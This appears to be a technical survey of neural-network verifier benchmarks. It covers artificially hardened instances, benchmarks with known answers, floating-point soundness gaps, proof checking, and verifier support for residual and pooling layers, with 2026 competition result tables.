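If artificially hard instances were a good substitute for naturally hard ones, the same tools should do well on both. The table shows how many properties five tools proved and how many counterexamples they found on ReluSplitter and two image benchmarks.

| Proofs / counterexamples | ReluSplitter (120) | CIFAR-100 (200) | Certified training (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
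| α,β-CROWN | 96 / 24 | 127 / 33 | 27 / 11 |
| Vibecheck | 96 / 24 | 125 / 33 | 22 / 11 |
| ACT | 90 / 18 | 35 / 14 | 0 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 / 24 | 104 / 33 | 16 / 4 |
| PyRAT | 70 / 24 | 88 / 31 | 6 / 10 |

The two leading tools remain ahead, but ACT's relative performance varies by benchmark. ACT proved more properties than NeuralSAT and PyRAT on ReluSplitter, but far fewer on CIFAR-100 and none on the certified networks. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the added ReLUs because the networks also differ in size. ReluSplitter's networks have at most 625,000 parameters, while CIFAR-100's have at least 2.5 million.

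A more specific concern is that developers could design a verifier to undo the changes. In the example above, the two new ReLUs always switch at the same point, and together they only return z. A developer could write a simplification step that recognises such pairs and removes them before verification begins. The tool would then do much better on the benchmark without improving on networks trained for a purpose, where an unstable ReLU usually changes the output.

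Artificial instances are more informative when they are hard for the same reason as instances from an application. TwinStream's networks have two halves that cancel out, and bounds that ignore the relation between the halves are far too loose. The doubled networks in NN4Sys and the subtraction in LinearizeNN now pose the same problem. TwinStream's networks did nothing useful and looked unrealistic in 2017, but they were a reasonable test of a problem that later arose in applications.

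Large numbers of unstable ReLUs can also occur in unaltered networks. Widening the allowed input set tends to produce more of them, and it greatly lengthened Katz and colleagues' robustness proofs for ACAS Xu. ReluSplitter can also start from a network with a meaningful specification, and the altered instance keeps the original property. A useful experiment would make the same ACAS Xu network harder to verify in two ways, by widening the range of encounters and by splitting stable ReLUs. If the tools ranked similarly in both cases, researchers would have better reason to use altered networks to prepare for harder applications.

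## Hard instances built with known answers

ReluSplitter makes an instance harder without changing its answer, but this is little help in checking a tool's result if nobody knows the answer to the original. A known answer matters most when a tool reports "holds", because the competition's organisers can check a counterexample but not a claim that none exists.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 competition. The verifier Marabou reported that every property in the vision-transformer benchmark held, and no other tool found a violation. Marabou's result was unsound because of a problem with an external solver it used. The properties may all have been true anyway, but the benchmark provided no way to check whether they were.

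Several groups of researchers have therefore started from the answer and built the instance around it.

### Logic formulas as networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester made the SAT ReLU benchmark from logic formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) explains how to turn such a formula into a network with one hidden layer.

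Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or not b" fails only when a = 0 and b = 1, so the unit ReLU(b − a) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other three. Every clause gets a unit of this kind, and the first output of the network is

y₁ = 1 − (sum of the clause units),

which equals 1 exactly when all the clauses are true.

The inputs of the network can also be fractions, which would break the encoding. Take the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". No choice of true and false satisfies all four, but at a = b = 0.5 every clause unit outputs 0 and y₁ is 1. A second output excludes such inputs:

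y₂ = sum over all inputs of (x − ReLU(2x − 1)).

Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. At a = b = 0.5, y₂ is 1, so that input is not a counterexample.

Manino and colleagues adapted this encoding from the NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues, but had to correct it. The original condition was meant to force an input to be close to 0 or 1, but every number between 0 and 1 meets it.

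To generate a satisfiable formula, they choose the truth values first and then add random clauses that those values satisfy. To generate an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradictory clauses "a" and "not a", then repeatedly replace some clause C with two clauses, "C or d" and "C or not d". Whether d is true or false, one of the two new clauses reduces to C, so the formula stays unsatisfiable.

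The competition uses 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables. A tool that always printed "holds" would gain 500 points and lose 7,500. In 2026, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 correctly. But the networks are very simple, so they cannot reveal bugs in how a tool handles convolutions, pooling or smooth functions. A tool can also exploit their structure. SobolBox, for example, has a special search mode for problems with binary inputs and outputs.

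### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

Most verifiers first run a quick attack to look for a counterexample, and start the expensive proof search only if the attack fails. To test the proof search itself, a benchmark needs violated properties that attacks do not find. Zhou and colleagues, who include the leader of the α,β-CROWN team, trained networks to have them:

1. They generated random points with 10, 25 or 75 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and gave each point a random label.
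2. For half of the points, they chose a counterexample near a corner of the allowed box, changing every input by 98% to 100% of epsilon. Epsilon was 0.2 or 0.5.
3. They trained the network to give the wrong label at each chosen counterexample and the right label everywhere else in the boxes.
4. They attacked the trained network with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second set of attacks called AutoAttack. They kept a planted counterexample only if all of these attacks failed.

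The two training goals conflict. If the wrong label wins by a wide margin at the planted point, the scores nearby also shift towards it and guide an attack to the point. Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the network once the wrong label was ahead by 0.01. For the second goal, they used adversarial training. Training on only the newest attack often undid what the network had learned from earlier ones, so they kept the 300 most recent attacks on each point and trained on all of them.

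Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 were not found. They occupy very small regions of the input space. In one network with an epsilon of 0.5, the planted inputs were on average about 0.0003 from a correctly classified input.

Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers on the 26 networks and found that three verifiers gave false proofs. The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors both came from average pooling, an operation that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling correctly only when the window moved by its own width. Otherwise, it returned wrong bounds without warning. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools wrongly reported all nine properties as proved when they split on the network's units. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

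Two of the four verifiers gave the same wrong answers because they shared code. This weakens a common reason for trusting a result, namely that several tools agree on it.

The third, the 2023 competition version of Marabou, gave false proofs for 19 of 20 properties on two small vision transformers and for all ten on a network with smooth, S-shaped tanh activations. Its developers suspected the interaction with the optimiser Gurobi but did not find the exact cause. These results cast further doubt on its perfect score on the competition's vision transformers.

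No tool gave a false proof on the other networks, but this is only modest evidence of soundness. Among the points without a planted counterexample, α,β-CROWN proved fewer than half of the properties on the convolutional ReLU networks. When a verifier runs out of time, it returns no verdict, so the test cannot expose its bugs.

Zhou and colleagues included those ordinary points so that developers could not assume that every property was violated. The 2025 competition version lost this protection because its description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, states that all instances are violated. A developer could therefore have avoided every penalty by never letting the tool answer "holds". The 2026 description omits that statement.

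### Properties that certainly hold

A hidden counterexample tests whether a tool wrongly reports that a property holds. To measure how much a tool can prove, researchers need difficult properties that are true. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriStress-GT (GT for "ground truth"), a program that generates nine kinds of robustness instances. For most of these kinds, a short mathematical argument shows that the property holds.

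**Paired biases.** Take two ReLUs that receive the same number s, with 0.5 added to one of them. Since a ReLU never decreases,

ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s) ≥ 0

for every s. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1. The first ReLU then lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1. Separate interval bounds allow the first to be 0 while the second is 1, which gives a difference of −1. The triangle relaxation does better but still allows −0.25, at s = −0.5. A verifier can settle the pair by splitting on the second ReLU. If s is negative, the second ReLU is 0 and the difference cannot be negative. If s is positive, both ReLUs are active and the difference is exactly 0.5.

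VeriStress-GT puts many such pairs in a convolutional network. The score of the correct label is a positive constant plus the average of all the differences, and every other score is 0, so the correct label always has the highest score. With 32 pairs at each position of a 16 by 16 grid, there would be 8,192 differences to bound, and a verifier that treats the ReLUs separately loses some precision on each.

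**Activation patterns.** Here the inputs of two ReLUs are γ + t and γ − t, where γ is a small positive number and t depends on the network's input. They add up to 2γ, so the larger is always at least γ and they can never both be negative. If γ is 0.1 and t lies between −1 and 1, both ReLUs are unstable, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both to be 0. The score of the correct label is the smallest of the pairs' results, so one badly bounded pair is enough to prevent a proof.

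For a small ReLU network, mixed integer programming can find the exact size r of the smallest input change that makes another label score as high as the correct one. The property holds for any epsilon below r, but at 0.999r a verifier can prove it only if its approximation error is very small.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, with a ten-minute limit for most of them. The table shows how many properties each verifier proved. A dash means the verifier did not support the networks.

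| Kind of instance | Why the property holds | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns (14) | two ReLUs are never both inactive | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Paired biases (46) | a ReLU never decreases | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Exact radius (31) | epsilon is below the computed limit | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corners (22) | a convex function is highest at a corner of the box | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
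| Constant on the box (5) | the first layers send the whole box to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contracting layers (50) | each layer shrinks differences | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention, two kinds (35) | the attention output can change only a little | 35 | 35 | 17 | – | – |
| Polynomial networks (22) | a search found no change of label in the box | 16 | 11 | 0 | – | – |

PyRAT was the only tool to prove all 14 activation-pattern instances, taking 21 seconds on average, while Marabou proved two. On the exact-radius instances, NeuralSAT came first, and PyRAT and Marabou did equally well. The tools ran without graphics processors, which probably reduced α,β-CROWN's performance the most, so their ranking is not comparable with the competition's.

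In the five "constant on the box" instances, the constant first layers feed a network of up to 50 layers. The tools that supported these networks proved every property in about four to six seconds on average. Depth adds little difficulty if nothing varies in the deeper layers.

Although all 225 properties should hold, Marabou reported five violations, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. If r is 0.1 and epsilon is 0.0999, the nearest real counterexample lies 0.0001 outside the box, so a tool that ignores small breaches of its constraints will accept that counterexample.

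Some of the "ground truth" labels are not fully certain. An exact-radius label depends on an optimiser that rounds numbers, which matters when epsilon is within a hundredth of a percent of r, as it is in some instances. The labels of the polynomial networks are based on a numerical search from 50 random starting points. No tool proved six of those 22 properties, so the only evidence for these six is a failed search for a counterexample, a weakness the project was meant to remove.

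A program that always printed "holds" would get full marks on the 225 instances, as it would on the competition's vision transformers. Troxell and colleagues found their most serious bug in a separate test, where they set epsilon above r so that the property was violated. The bug was in a popular open-source verifier they do not name.

A network might misclassify a picture of a stop sign as "yield", "speed limit" or any other wrong label, and any such error would be a robustness counterexample. The verifier should return "violated" if any of these errors is possible, and "holds" only if it has ruled out all of them. In one preliminary step, the faulty tool instead returned the result for the last label it checked, so it could report that the property held when "yield" was possible but the last label was not. The developers corrected the mistake after Troxell and colleagues reported it.

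### Five measures of difficulty

A timeout does not show why an instance was hard. Troxell and colleagues therefore propose a Difficulty Profile of five numbers that can be calculated without running a verifier. Let μ(x) be the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label at input x, and let x₁, …, x_N be sample inputs from the allowed set.

- **The sampled margin** is the smallest lead among the samples, M = min μ(xᵢ). The true margin may be smaller, since the samples can miss the worst input.
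- **The relative interval gap** measures how much of the margin interval bounds lose. If L is their lower limit on μ, the gap is G = (M − L)/(|M| + η), where η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
- **The unstable fraction** is U = (number of unstable units)/(number of nonlinear units). A smooth unit counts as unstable if its slope varies by more than a set amount.
- **The local complexity** estimates how many different linear pieces μ has in the allowed set. The gradient ∇μ lists how fast μ changes with each input. Dividing each sampled gradient by the largest gradient size in the set and rounding the result to a grid gives a value q(xᵢ), and A = log(number of different values of q(xᵢ)).
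- **The effective dimension** estimates how many inputs matter. It is the average over the samples of D = (sum of |gᵢ|)²/(sum of gᵢ² + η), where the gᵢ are the entries of the gradient. If r inputs matter equally and the rest not at all, D is about r.

For example, adding 0.1 to the single pair of ReLUs above gives a lead of μ = 0.1 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), so M is 0.1. Interval bounds give L = 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so G is about 10. Both ReLUs are unstable, so U is 1. The slope of μ is 1 for s between −0.5 and 0 and zero elsewhere, so there are two different pieces and A is log 2, or about 0.69. A quarter of evenly spread samples fall on the sloping part, so D is about 0.25.

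Troxell and colleagues also applied the profile to two older competition benchmarks. In one, a set of digit classifiers, the last 16 instances have a G of at least 200,000, far above the rest. In the other, a set of convolutional networks, at most two tools proved each of instances 10 to 16, all of which have an effective dimension above 1,000. The input-corner instances have almost no local complexity and an effective dimension near zero, yet the tools slowed down on them as G grew.

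These patterns suggest where a tool performs poorly, but they don't establish why. G is particularly hard to interpret because it divides by the margin. If the constant in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, G would rise from 10 to 1,000, although the interval bounds would be exactly as loose as before. A very high G can therefore mean loose bounds, a small margin or both. Troxell and colleagues also tried more than 20 other measures and dropped most of them because they predicted running time or timeouts poorly, so the five they kept need testing on new instances and tools. One of the rejected measures was the number of parameters, which did not separate easy large networks from hard small ones.

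### Synthetic tests and real use

A bug found with a synthetic network is still a real bug. The error in average pooling could have affected any network with that kind of layer, whatever its purpose. Zhou and colleagues compare their method to fuzzing, in which programmers feed a program artificial inputs to make it fail, even if no user would ever enter them.

A result with no errors is less informative, because it covers only the operations and sizes in the benchmark. Speed results also transfer poorly between benchmarks. PyRAT beat α,β-CROWN on the activation patterns but did far worse on Kaulen's certified-training instances. Because SoundnessBench's points and labels are random, a proof about one of its networks gives no information about the safety of any system.

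A benchmark with known answers can still use a network from a real application. The exact-radius method works on any ReLU network small enough for the optimiser. The ACAS Xu networks may be small enough, so a benchmark author could try to compute the exact distance from a given encounter to the nearest change of advisory. The author could then create two instances, with epsilon just below and just above that distance. Their answers would be known, apart from rounding error in the optimiser. Someone who knows the application would still have to say which changes of advisory are dangerous.

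### The verified network and the program that runs

Even a correct proof usually covers only the network in exact arithmetic, not the rounding in the program that runs it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the program in use. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

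Two sums show the problem. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, a number has only 24 significant binary digits, so

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

In double precision the result is 1. The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may not always use the same order, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

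An attacker can build such a sum into a network and use the result as a switch. The network behaves well in exact arithmetic and passes verification, but on a machine with a particular precision or order of operations, the switch flips and the network gives different answers. Szász and colleagues built such networks, which misled every verifier tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse how the network behaves without rounding, not how it runs on the machine.

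The attack requires someone who can design the network and knows where it will run. The problem is milder for honest developers, because rounding matters mainly when the margin is very small. Even with a comfortable margin, the verifier would have to bound the rounding errors to guarantee that they don't invalidate the proof. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as another way to make practical soundness achievable.

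### Networks as C programs

One way to close the gap is to verify the program itself. Software verifiers, which engineers use to find bugs in ordinary code, can reason about rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but a program that computes it in single precision can violate this property. In single precision, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994.

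Manino and colleagues know the right answers for most of the programs. For individual mathematical functions, they tried every single-precision input. For other programs, including 96 SAT ReLU networks, the answers follow from how the programs were built. The exception is a group of 331 programs translated from older VNN-COMP benchmarks. For these, they reran the known counterexamples on the C code and removed two properties whose counterexamples no longer worked. For the 125 properties in this group that should hold, they had to trust verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

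| Software verifier | Correct | False "violated" | False "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. All ten of PeSCo's false "holds" answers were on SAT ReLU networks. Many of the false alarms came from programs that call mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose exact rounding the C language leaves to each implementation. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions from the MUSL library, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no errors on such programs. But with the same library, most answers from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong.

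Exact verification also scales poorly. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, solved 16 of the 96 SAT ReLU programs, none with more than eight variables. α,β-CROWN, which does not model the rounding in the C code, solves similar networks with up to 100 variables. For networks of useful size, engineers can currently get proofs only about an idealised network.

Known answers helped the developers of these tools. ESBMC's 2023 version gives 295 wrong answers on the benchmark, largely because of a faulty algorithm that nobody had noticed before the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version gives none. Progress since then has been uneven, with 231 correct and ten wrong answers in 2025, and 114 correct and none wrong in 2026.

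### Checking both kinds of answer

Rounding affects even the simpler task of checking a counterexample. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) has a highest output of 0.5, so it satisfies the property that y is at most 0.50005. A tool might still offer x = 0.5 as a counterexample, since the output there is only 0.00005 below the bound. Under the 2026 tolerance of 0.0001, this false "violated" answer gets full points, as does the correct answer, "holds".

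Ladner and colleagues evaluate every counterexample with one fixed version of the reference program, on a processor of the type the team chose. This makes the verdicts reproducible. They acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary might still get a different verdict with another implementation.

A "holds" answer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) deals with verifiers that produce such proofs. Each proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the remaining linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

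The same small network can serve as an example, now with the property that y is at most 0.6. With r = ReLU(x) and s = ReLU(x − 0.5), a counterexample would need r − 2s > 0.6. The proof has two branches:

- If r is inactive, r = 0. Multiplying s ≥ 0 by 2 gives 2s ≥ 0, so y = −2s is at most 0.
- If r is active, r = x. Adding s ≥ 0 and s ≥ x − 0.5, each multiplied by 1, gives 2s ≥ x − 0.5, so y = x − 2s is at most 0.5.

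Both results contradict y > 0.6. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

For larger networks, these proofs become huge, because the verifier records every intermediate bound it derives in case a later step uses it. Isac and colleagues identify the bounds that the final contradictions depend on and delete the others. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

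The technique is not yet a general solution for the competition. Isac and colleagues' proofs come from a verifier based on linear programming and case splits, and Zhou and colleagues point out that such proofs cannot test most other, independently developed tools. A proof also starts from the constraints that the verifier derived from the network file. If the verifier misread the file, for instance by moving a pooling window the wrong distance, a checker that started from the same constraints would accept a valid proof about the wrong network. The constraints also describe exact arithmetic, so the proof would not cover rounding in the deployed program.

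## Residual and pooling networks

Most early verifiers accepted only networks that alternate linear layers and ReLUs in a single chain from input to output. Few modern image networks have this structure. A residual network also adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output, and a pooling layer shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values. A verifier has to accept these layers and also bound their outputs tightly enough to prove something. Many tools in the 2026 competition accepted the layers but could not compute tight enough bounds.

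### Why the early tools stopped at chains

A chain is easy to describe and to program. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, write the whole network as two equations that repeat for every layer k:

ẑₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ zₖ + bₖ₊₁ and zₖ = σ(ẑₖ),

where σ is the nonlinear function. A program for such networks needs only a list of matrices and one rule for σ. Convolutional layers fit this form, because a convolution is a set of linear units that share weights. As late as 2023, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, still defined a network as layers that connect only to the next one.

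Ehlers's tool Planet was an early exception because it allows any network without loops, whether or not its units form layers. Planet turns each unit into a few constraints of a linear program, and a constraint can refer to any earlier unit, so a residual sum adds one equation. However, linear programs are slow to solve for large networks. The faster methods pass bounds from layer to layer, and their developers had to write separate code for every new way of connecting layers.

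A user whose tool accepts only chains of layers can rewrite the network instead. A value x known to be at least −1 can pass through a row of ReLUs as ReLU(x + 1), with 1 subtracted afterwards. This takes an extra unit for every carried value in every layer. James Ferlez had a similar problem with TLL Verify Bench, whose networks naturally have several parallel paths. Because many tools accept only fully connected chains, he stacked the paths into one chain with many zero weights. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest of these networks has 67 million parameters and two inputs.

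### Residual connections

A residual block computes x + F(x), where F stands for a few ordinary layers and the added x travels along a shortcut. Addition is linear, so the shortcut needs no relaxation. The difficulty is that the two terms depend on the same x. A block with a single ReLU shows the effect:

y = x − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

For x in [−1, 1], the output y = x − ReLU(x) is 0 when x is positive and x when x is negative, so its true range is [−1, 0]. Interval bounds put ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and give y the range [−2, 1], which is three times as wide. They allow x = −1 together with ReLU(x) = 1, although ReLU(−1) = 0.

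Linear bounds keep x as a variable. The upper line of the ReLU is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line is αx, with α between 0 and 1, so

x − (x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ x − αx.

The left side is (x − 1)/2, which is never below −1. With α = 1, the right side is 0. The linear bounds therefore give [−1, 0], the exact range. A slope of α = 0 would instead give an upper limit of 1, which is no better than the interval bound.

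To do this in a deep network, a verifier carries a linear expression back from the output to the input. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, give the rule for a linear layer ẑ = Wz + b. An expression aẑ + c in terms of the layer's output becomes

(aW)z + (ab + c)

in terms of its input. At an unstable ReLU, the sign of each coefficient determines whether the verifier substitutes the upper or the lower line. De Palma and colleagues compare this backward pass to backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training.

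The verifier needs two more rules for a network with branches. Each path into a sum receives the coefficient of the sum. When one value feeds several paths, the verifier waits for the coefficients from all of them and adds them up before going further back.

A second example shows why it has to wait. Let u = ReLU(x), with x again between −1 and 1, and let

y = u − ReLU(u − 0.5).

The true maximum of y is 0.5. Going backwards, the shortcut gives u the coefficient 1. On the other path, the ReLU has a negative coefficient, so for an upper limit the verifier uses its lower line, α(u − 0.5), which gives u the coefficient −α. The sum of the two is 1 − α, and the limit is

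y ≤ (1 − α)u + 0.5α.

With α = 1, u cancels and the limit is exactly 0.5. If a program followed each path back to x separately, it would use the upper line of u on the shortcut and a lower line on the other path. Those two lines describe incompatible values of the same unit, so even the best slopes give a limit of 0.75.

Shortcuts thus need careful bookkeeping but little extra arithmetic. ReLUs require more computation, with or without shortcuts. To draw its lines, the verifier needs bounds on the input of every unstable ReLU, which it usually gets by running a bounding method on the part of the network before that unit. De Palma and colleagues warn that computing these intermediate bounds can easily take up most of the time. Ferrari and colleagues ran into memory limits, so they let all units in a layer share their slopes instead of storing separate ones for each.

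### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer divides its input into small windows, often two by two, and outputs the largest value in each. Bunel and colleagues' early experiments handled it by rewriting the maximum with ReLUs, using

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

Rewriting max(a, b) as a + ReLU(b − a) is exact, but it can loosen the bounds. Suppose a lies in [0, 2] and b in [1, 3]. Their maximum lies in [1, 3], which follows directly from the two ranges. In the rewritten form, b − a lies in [−1, 3], so the ReLU lies in [0, 3] and interval bounds give a sum in [0, 5]. Swapping a and b gives [1, 4], so the interval bounds also depend on the order of the inputs.

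Linear bounds recover most of the loss. Either order gives the upper bound 0.25a + 0.75b + 0.75, which is at most 3.5, and the best lower line restores the lower bound of 1.

Rewriting also adds units. A window of four values needs three ReLUs, two to compare the values in pairs and one to compare the winners. The first pooling layer of VGG-16, a classifier in the competition, computes 802,816 maxima of four values, so the rewriting would add about 2.4 million ReLUs for that layer alone. Ehlers wanted to avoid such an expansion and gave the maximum its own linear constraints. For m = max(a, b), with lower limits l_a and l_b, they are

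m ≥ a, m ≥ b, m ≤ a + b − l_a − l_b + max(l_a, l_b).

In the example, the last constraint becomes m ≤ a + b, which allows 5 when a = 2 and b = 3. The verifier therefore still needs the interval limit of 3. Ehlers describes these constraints as the tightest linear ones possible, which is true if only the lower limits are known. With the upper limits as well, the example allows

m ≤ a/2 + b and m ≤ b/2 + 1.5.

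Together these two are exact at all four corners of the allowed rectangle. For example, at a = 2 and b = 1 they limit m to its true value, 2, whereas m ≤ a + b and the interval limit together would allow 3.

A max pool becomes linear when one input is always the largest. If b lay between 2.5 and 3 instead, its lowest value would exceed the highest value of a, and the pool would always output b. This corresponds to a stable ReLU. If several inputs could be the largest, a branch-and-bound verifier can split on which one is, as Planet does. A two-by-two window then gives up to four cases, compared with two for a ReLU. The number is often smaller because inputs that cannot be the largest need no case.

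### Layers that stay linear, and other nonlinear units

Average pooling outputs the mean of each window, so it is linear and needs no relaxation. With the same a and b, (a + b)/2 lies between 0.5 and 2.5.

Batch normalisation is also linear once training has finished. During training it rescales each value using the mean and variance of the current group of examples, but the finished network uses fixed numbers. For a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ, and learned constants γ and β, it computes

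y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If μ = 4, σ = 3, γ = 1.5 and β = 1, this is just y = 0.5x − 1. A developer can multiply the weights of the preceding linear layer by 0.5, adjust its bias and delete the normalisation layer. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, though rounding may differ slightly.

Code for these linear layers can still be wrong, as with the average-pooling error that Zhou and colleagues found in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

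Some of the competition's pooling networks contain other nonlinear units as well. The Collins Aerospace object detector uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number γ instead of setting them to zero. Antal and colleagues relax it with a triangle much like the ordinary ReLU's. Its lower sides are γx and x, and its upper side is

((u − γl)x + ul(γ − 1))/(u − l).

With γ = 0.1 and x between −1 and 1, the upper bound on the leaky ReLU is 0.55x + 0.45. At x = 0 this is 0.45 too high, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary ReLU, so the leaky version is slightly easier to bound. The same detector also squares some values. A square is curved everywhere, so splitting its input range into finitely many pieces does not make it linear, and the simple guarantee that branch and bound will eventually finish no longer holds.

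The Traffic Signs networks combine max pooling and batch normalisation with a sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. If a sign unit's input can be slightly negative or slightly positive, its output can be either −1 or +1. No tool proved any property of these networks. The jumps are a more likely reason than the pooling, because four tools proved properties of VGG-16, which also uses max pooling.

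### Which tools accept which layers

Developers don't fully describe what their tools support. The next table compares the layers they name for each tool with the layers in networks the tool proved something about in 2026, based on the results of Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Layers its developers name | Residual networks with proofs | Max-pooling networks with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | convolution, residual, max and average pooling, recurrent, transformers | yes | yes |
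| Vibecheck | none | yes | yes |
| PyRAT | convolution, recurrent, transformers | yes | yes |
| NeuralSAT | none | yes | yes |
| NNV | convolution, recurrent, image segmentation | yes | yes |
| Bright | convolution | yes | no |
| ACT | none | yes | no |
| n2v | none | yes | no |
| CORA | none | yes | no |
| nnenum | convolution, "some support" for residual | yes | no |
| SuperSimple | none, but builds on α,β-CROWN's library | yes | no |
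| Agate | most common operations | no | no |

SobolBox is missing because it only samples and never proves anything. It accepts almost any layer, but it returns "unknown" if more than 21,201 inputs vary.

Bright's developers mention only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, but the tool proved 193 properties of residual image classifiers. For CORA, n2v and nnenum, the evidence comes mainly from LinearizeNN, where the shortcut carries only four inputs. A tool with a "no" may still support the layer, because the competition report omits tools that timed out on every instance. ACT, n2v, NNV, nnenum and SuperSimple list VGG-16 among their benchmarks but solved none of its instances.

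Residual connections are no longer a reason to keep a network out of the competition, since 11 of the 13 tools proved at least one property of a network that has them. Only five did so for a network with max pooling, so fewer tools support it, or at least fewer support it well enough to prove anything. The following benchmarks test whether the existing support is sufficient.

| Benchmark | Instances | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit |
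|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 20 minutes |
| YOLO | 72 | unclear | 8,112 | 5 minutes |
| CCTSDB | 39 | 100,000 | 2 | 6 minutes |
| Collins detector | 6 | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 hour |

The competition report lists the YOLO benchmark with 1 to 308 inputs and up to 37 million parameters, nearly the same figures as for the NN4Sys database networks. This looks like a copying error, because the YOLO benchmark's description specifies an image of 52 by 52 pixels with three colour channels, or 8,112 inputs.

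The results below give proofs first and counterexamples second. A dash means that the tool solved nothing or did not enter.

| Proofs / counterexamples | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | VGG-16 | YOLO | CCTSDB | Collins detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 / 33 | 139 / 38 | 18 / 0 | 66 / 0 | 11 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| Vibecheck | 125 / 33 | 139 / 39 | 16 / 0 | 64 / 0 | 11 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| PyRAT | 88 / 31 | 75 / 35 | 15 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 11 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
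| NeuralSAT | 104 / 33 | 100 / 36 | 15 / 0 | 64 / 0 | – | – |
| NNV | 93 / 12 | 80 / 10 | – | – | 11 / 28 | 0 / 2 |
| Bright | 89 / 33 | 104 / 36 | – | – | – | – |
| n2v | 0 / 32 | 0 / 35 | – | – | – | 0 / 6 |
| SuperSimple | 0 / 33 | 0 / 35 | – | 8 / 0 | – | – |
| ACT | 35 / 14 | – | – | – | – | – |

### The residual classifiers

The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two residual networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. Both have eight residual blocks and two fully connected layers, but one has 17 convolutional layers and the other has 19. The larger one is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The TinyImageNet benchmark uses a network with 17 convolutional layers to sort images into 200 classes. Its description gives an image size of 64 by 64 pixels, but the network's 9,408 inputs correspond to 56 by 56 pixels with three color channels, so the images were probably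 cropped.

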